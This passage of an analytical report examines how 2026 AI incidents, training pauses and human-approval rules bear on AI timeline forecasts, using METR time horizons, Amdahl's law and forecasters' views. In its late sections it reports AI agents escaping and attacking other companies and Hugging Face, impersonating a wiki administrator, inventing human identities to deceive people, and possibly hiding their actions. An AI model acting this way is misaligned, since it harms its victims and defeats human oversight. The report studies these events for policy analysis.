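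Even one of the original five questions could easily fit the cases by luck. If coin tosses decided every answer, there would be about a one-in-four chance that at least one question sorted the 14 cases with three or fewer mistakes, counting either a yes or a no as predicting a long restriction. With four or fewer mistakes, the chance is above 60%. Several of the long cases were also chosen for the table because they were long. The November order against Waymo is a fairer test because its outcome is still open. The state has set conditions for return, which might point to a short ban, but Waymo's repair is unproven, and the agency that decides has little to gain from ending the ban.

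## What pullbacks mean for AI timelines

California's freeway order limits where Waymo's cars may drive, and a company that keeps human reviewers limits what its agents may do. Neither step makes any AI model less capable. An incident can therefore change forecasts of how widely people will use AI without changing forecasts of what AI will be able to do. A pause in training can change forecasts of AI's abilities without changing forecasts of its use.

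### Ability and adoption

A forecast of ability estimates when some AI system will first manage a task. The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts when a *superhuman AI researcher* will arrive. That is roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. One company could reach that point with a model it never sells. A forecast of adoption also depends on customers, regulators and managers, the people an incident frightens.

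Public pullbacks mostly don't affect research inside the AI laboratories. A bank that makes its staff approve a coding agent's changes has no control over how Anthropic's engineers use the same agent. Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. In the same period, Anthropic froze some of its training environments and moved about 150 engineers to security work, and Amodei called for a slower pace.

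The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Even so, it would be hard to argue from these numbers that the summer's incidents slowed Anthropic's research.

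A training pause, by contrast, can hold back capabilities without stopping adoption. OpenAI's September pause stopped its strongest models from improving, but ChatGPT kept running and customers kept finding uses for it. If people already give models less freedom than the models can handle, adoption can continue for some time without more capable models.

Pullbacks could affect AI timelines by reducing AI companies' revenue. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added that revenue to the evidence they use to estimate when AI will automate coding. If incidents frightened customers into spending less, developers would have less to spend on computing, and AI capabilities would grow more slowly a year or two later. That would take a much larger pullback than any in 2026, when OpenAI and Meta were signing up millions of customers for personal agents.

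### How much time OpenAI's pauses cost

Forecasters often measure ability by METR's *time horizon*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon doesn't measure autonomy in this report's sense, because it doesn't measure how long the agent itself works or who supervises it. An agent usually finishes such a task several times faster than a person would.

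METR's time horizon has been doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that some abilities are still improving exponentially but are increasingly hard to measure.

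OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total. If they were full stops with no catch-up, they delayed every later milestone at OpenAI by 25 days. With time horizons doubling every four months, 25 days of growth multiplies the horizon by about 1.15, so a model that would have had a 100-hour horizon would instead have one of about 87 hours.

The true figure could be higher or lower. The August pause covered only reinforcement learning on the models that OpenAI meant to release, so other research continued. But OpenAI also abandoned a training run in September. If that run had been going for a month and OpenAI could reuse none of it, the delay would be about 55 days, and the horizon would be 73 hours instead of 100.

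The delay for the industry as a whole may be close to zero. The longest horizon at any moment is the leading company's, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 less than six weeks after OpenAI resumed training.

Nobody could find a gap this small in METR's data. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or nearly five months of growth at four months per doubling. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. That is reassuring for anyone extrapolating the trend, but a real slowdown of 10% would be easy to miss. It would add about 12 days to each doubling, and after about nine months it would have delayed growth by more than both pauses.

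Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, shows that equal multiples of the time horizon aren't equally hard to gain, since going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The unevenness is between about 2 and 30 minutes, so in these calculations it mainly affects comparisons with older models.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how AI performs on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months of growth. If Naam is right, confusing benchmark tasks with real work causes a far larger forecasting error than ignoring the pauses.

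Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Both pauses fell within those months and may have contributed. But the gap at Google is just as wide, so something other than OpenAI's pauses probably explains most of it.

### How human approval limits speed

Approval rules cost time in a different way. Suppose a job takes a person ten hours. One of those hours goes on decisions and checks that must stay with a person, and AI does the other nine hours' work 20 times faster, in 27 minutes. The job now takes 1 hour 27 minutes, so it is about seven times faster, not 20. If a share h of the work stays human and the rest runs s times faster,

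total gain = 1/(h + (1−h)/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much extra processors speed up a program. With h = 0.1 and s = 20, the formula gives 6.9. The table shows other combinations.

| Share that stays human | AI 5 times faster | 20 times faster | 100 times faster | No limit on AI speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.8 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 10% | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
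| 5% | 4.2 | 10.3 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 4.8 | 16.8 | 50 | 100 |

If humans still do a share h of the work, the total speedup can't exceed 1/h, however fast AI becomes. A fixed approval rule therefore gives up more potential speedup as AI improves. If AI's speed doubled every four months, it would rise from 20 to 160 times human speed in a year, but with humans still doing a tenth of the work, the total speedup would rise only from 6.9 to 9.5. Halving the human share on the first day would raise it to 10.3, even if AI got no faster. An approval rule that barely slows work today could greatly reduce the rate of progress later.

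Running several agents at once doesn't remove the limit. A reviewer who checks one job while agents work on the next never has to wait, but still spends an hour on each job and so finishes at most ten times as many jobs as before.

In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot experiment, participants had eight hours of active work to make a script for training a model run faster. METR randomly assigned them to use Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8, which is modest for a much stronger model. The speed-up would be 1.8 if the newer model left 40% of the work untouched and did the rest four times faster, but also if it left only 10% untouched and did the rest twice as fast. One measurement therefore can't show how much of the limit comes from people.

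Some of the human share comes from limits in what models can do rather than from rules. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. While that remains true, people will have to choose research directions even in a laboratory with no approval rules. The superhuman AI researcher milestone is in effect the point at which a laboratory could set h to zero.

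How much a rule limits speed depends on what it covers. Only 0.8% of the actions Anthropic sampled were irreversible, so having a person approve only those would add little to h. Having a person read every line an agent writes could easily keep h at 20%, which would limit the speedup to fivefold.

### An illustrative forecast

Suppose a forecaster expects a milestone in AI ability to arrive 24 to 48 months from now, with every month in that range equally likely. The median and the average are both 36 months. The forecaster then adds three kinds of pullback, all of which affect the whole industry before the milestone arrives.

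Six two-week pauses add up to a delay of 12 weeks, or just under three months. OpenAI had two short pauses in the second half of 2026 and expected more, so six in three years would be half that rate. A 10% chance of a five-year stop adds six months to the average delay (a tenth of 60 months). A year at half speed, the kind of slowdown that Amodei calls pacing, also causes a six-month delay.

| Forecast | Median | Average | Chance within three years |
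|---|---|---|---|
| No pullbacks | 36 months | 36 months | 50% |
| With six two-week pauses | 39 months | 39 months | 38% |
| And a 10% chance of a five-year stop | 40 months | 45 months | 35% |
| And a year at half speed | 46 months | 51 months | 12% |

The 10% chance of a five-year stop delays the average date of the milestone by six months, but the median by little more than one month. If the stop happens, the milestone arrives more than seven years from now. The median barely reflects that case, although it may matter most to an investor or a government.

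The chance of a stop has little effect on the median timeline until it reaches about 50%. With no other pullbacks, a 45% chance of a five-year stop would delay the median by ten months, while a 55% chance would delay it by more than four years.

These numbers depend heavily on the narrow range assumed at the start. If the milestone were equally likely to arrive at any time in the next six years, the six pauses would lower the chance of its arriving within three years only from 50% to 46%. The three-month delay would also be shorter if the leading developers did not all pause together, or if they made up some of the lost time afterward.

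The 10% is an invented figure, and the cases in earlier sections can't supply a real one because several were chosen for their long retreats. People disagree about whether a stop of a few months could turn into one of five years. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on the momentum of investment, which is easy to disrupt and hard to restart, so a pause probably means an AI winter. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, the researcher Katja Grace (2026) thinks there is little risk that progress won't restart for an extremely long time, because people won't forget about something so valuable.

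OpenAI and Replit had a lot to gain from returning and quickly did, which fits Grace's view. Gene therapy fits wolajacy's view better, since investors lost confidence and regulators had little reason to hurry. A pause that AI companies chose themselves would probably be short, while a legal ban could last much longer because officials would decide when to lift it.

### How forecasters treat incidents

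Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published the AI Futures Project's forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November. They all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They also give a 35–65% chance of AI able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Three months earlier, the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. METR's report on Anthropic was their main reason for the change.

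The exception makes this a conditional forecast, which readers can easily mistake for an unconditional one. Suppose someone accepts a 60% chance of arrival in 2027 without a slowdown, and thinks a substantial slowdown has a 25% chance and would rule 2027 out. Their overall chance of arrival in 2027 is 45%. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a similar exception in November. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if the current trajectory continues without slowing down.

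These forecasters want a slowdown that their forecasts leave out, and an alarming forecast could help bring one about. Christiano calls for a pause in improving the algorithms behind frontier AI until security and alignment catch up. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants companies to stop AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then to negotiate an international deal.

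Short pauses have had no visible effect on the AI Futures Project's forecast dates. Its August update, published a month after the break-in at Hugging Face, moved them slightly earlier, and its November update came after both of OpenAI's pauses. Ordinary revisions are far larger than any delay the pauses could cause. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The methods in the November update give dates for the superhuman AI researcher ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028.

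Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects full automation much later, with a median of 2040. In a joint interview with Kokotajlo, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that AI will improve itself explosively on a fixed supply of computing power over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. They therefore disagree about how research works, and fear of accidents plays little part in Erdil's later date. Erdil has also shortened his timelines since 2025, when he argued on Patel's podcast that human-level AI was about three decades away.

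Small, lasting restrictions matter much more if Erdil's longer timeline is right. A rule that slowed growth by 10% would delay a milestone one year away by about six weeks, but it would delay one 13 years away by about 17 months. Laws would also have more time to take effect. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January, most of its measures would begin after the date when the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher, but more than a decade before Erdil's median.

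In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor forecast how AI will be adopted. In his slides on the paper, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to come "over decades". He lists safety among the limits on how fast a technology spreads, along with learning, organisational change, laws and norms, and gives the example of self-driving cars, which took decades. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restates the thesis that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, and that this would hold even if AI began to improve itself.

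A forecast based on the decades that self-driving cars took already accounts for incidents, because those decades include the death in Tempe and the suspension of Cruise. Adding a separate delay for pullbacks would count them twice.

Their argument fits driverless taxis well, since Waymo needs permission for each new area and loses access to roads when its cars fail. It fits software less well. Trading programs kept spreading despite three crashes, and Meta's personal agent gained millions of accounts within weeks. The argument fits research inside AI companies worst, because a company can use its own models without waiting for customers or regulators to accept them. The guide's answer is that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI itself. That is plausible for a model that designs drugs, since somebody still has to run the trials, but less obvious for a model that writes better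 training code.

### Whether warning shots bring a strong response

Many people who fear advanced AI hope that a smaller accident will come first and push companies and governments to act. If they are right, forecasters should expect a long stop or a lasting slope loss after a sufficiently bad incident. The hope depends on four claims:

1. Weaker AI systems will fail visibly before stronger ones can do irreversible harm.
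2. People with the power to act will find out in time.
3. They will see the failure as a sign of a larger danger.
4. They will respond with measures strong and lasting enough to matter.

Visible failures came early in 2026. The best reason to expect early failures in general is that AI ability grows step by step, and clumsy systems leave traces. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were capable enough to break in but not to avoid discovery. A more capable system might hide its actions, so the absence of visible failures wouldn't prove that AI was safe. The interval between a warning and a catastrophe could also be short, perhaps less than a year if Christiano's one-in-three estimate is right.

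According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a post marking a year since the book of that name, OpenAI's agents began getting out in May and attacked other companies in July, but OpenAI didn't disclose this until the end of July, and then only partly. METR's investigation followed in late August. If AI's task horizon doubles every four months, it grows by about 40% during a two-month delay in disclosure. Victims outside the company can raise the alarm themselves, and OpenAI has since promised faster disclosure, though a company that reports on itself still decides what counts as an incident.

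People disagree more about what the failures mean. Moody (2026) argues in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* that calling agents "rogue" treats software like a person and hides the real issues. Someone who blames OpenAI's incidents on weak controls, as many security experts did, will want better security and see no reason to slow down.

But Moody also describes behaviour that is harder to blame on a loose setting. Agents took over an old German-language wiki as a message board and created an account that copied the administrator's name, with one letter replaced by a nearly identical Cyrillic one. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents invented human identities to deceive people. Better isolation would have kept these agents away from the public, but it wouldn't have changed what they tried to do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, paraphrases OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub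 Pachocki, as expecting AI to improve itself within a few years and saying that nobody is prepared for it.

The response to the incidents was real, but brief or unfinished. OpenAI kept stricter rules after its two pauses, but the lawsuit and the bills in Congress were still pending in early December, and development at Anthropic seems to have sped up. Pachocki said OpenAI would hold back further scaling as needed but couldn't do it alone. Each company has the same reason to wait for the others before holding back.

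In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes a way around this. One leading company would stop work on new capabilities on its own terms, move its researchers to alignment and products, and resume if its rivals didn't follow. Such a pause would limit the company's potential losses and could become industry-wide if rivals joined in. OpenAI's September pause doesn't test the idea, because its end depended on OpenAI's view of its own safeguards, not on what its rivals did.

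People who still expect a strong response can reasonably argue that the 2026 incidents did too little visible harm to count against their view, and that Congress could act faster after a worse one because the bills are already drafted. The best counterargument is that a response takes time. After the 2010 flash crash, regulators introduced new trading pauses within about a month, but they were extending existing rules for an industry they already supervised. The United States has no such regulator for frontier AI yet, and the bills would first have to create one.
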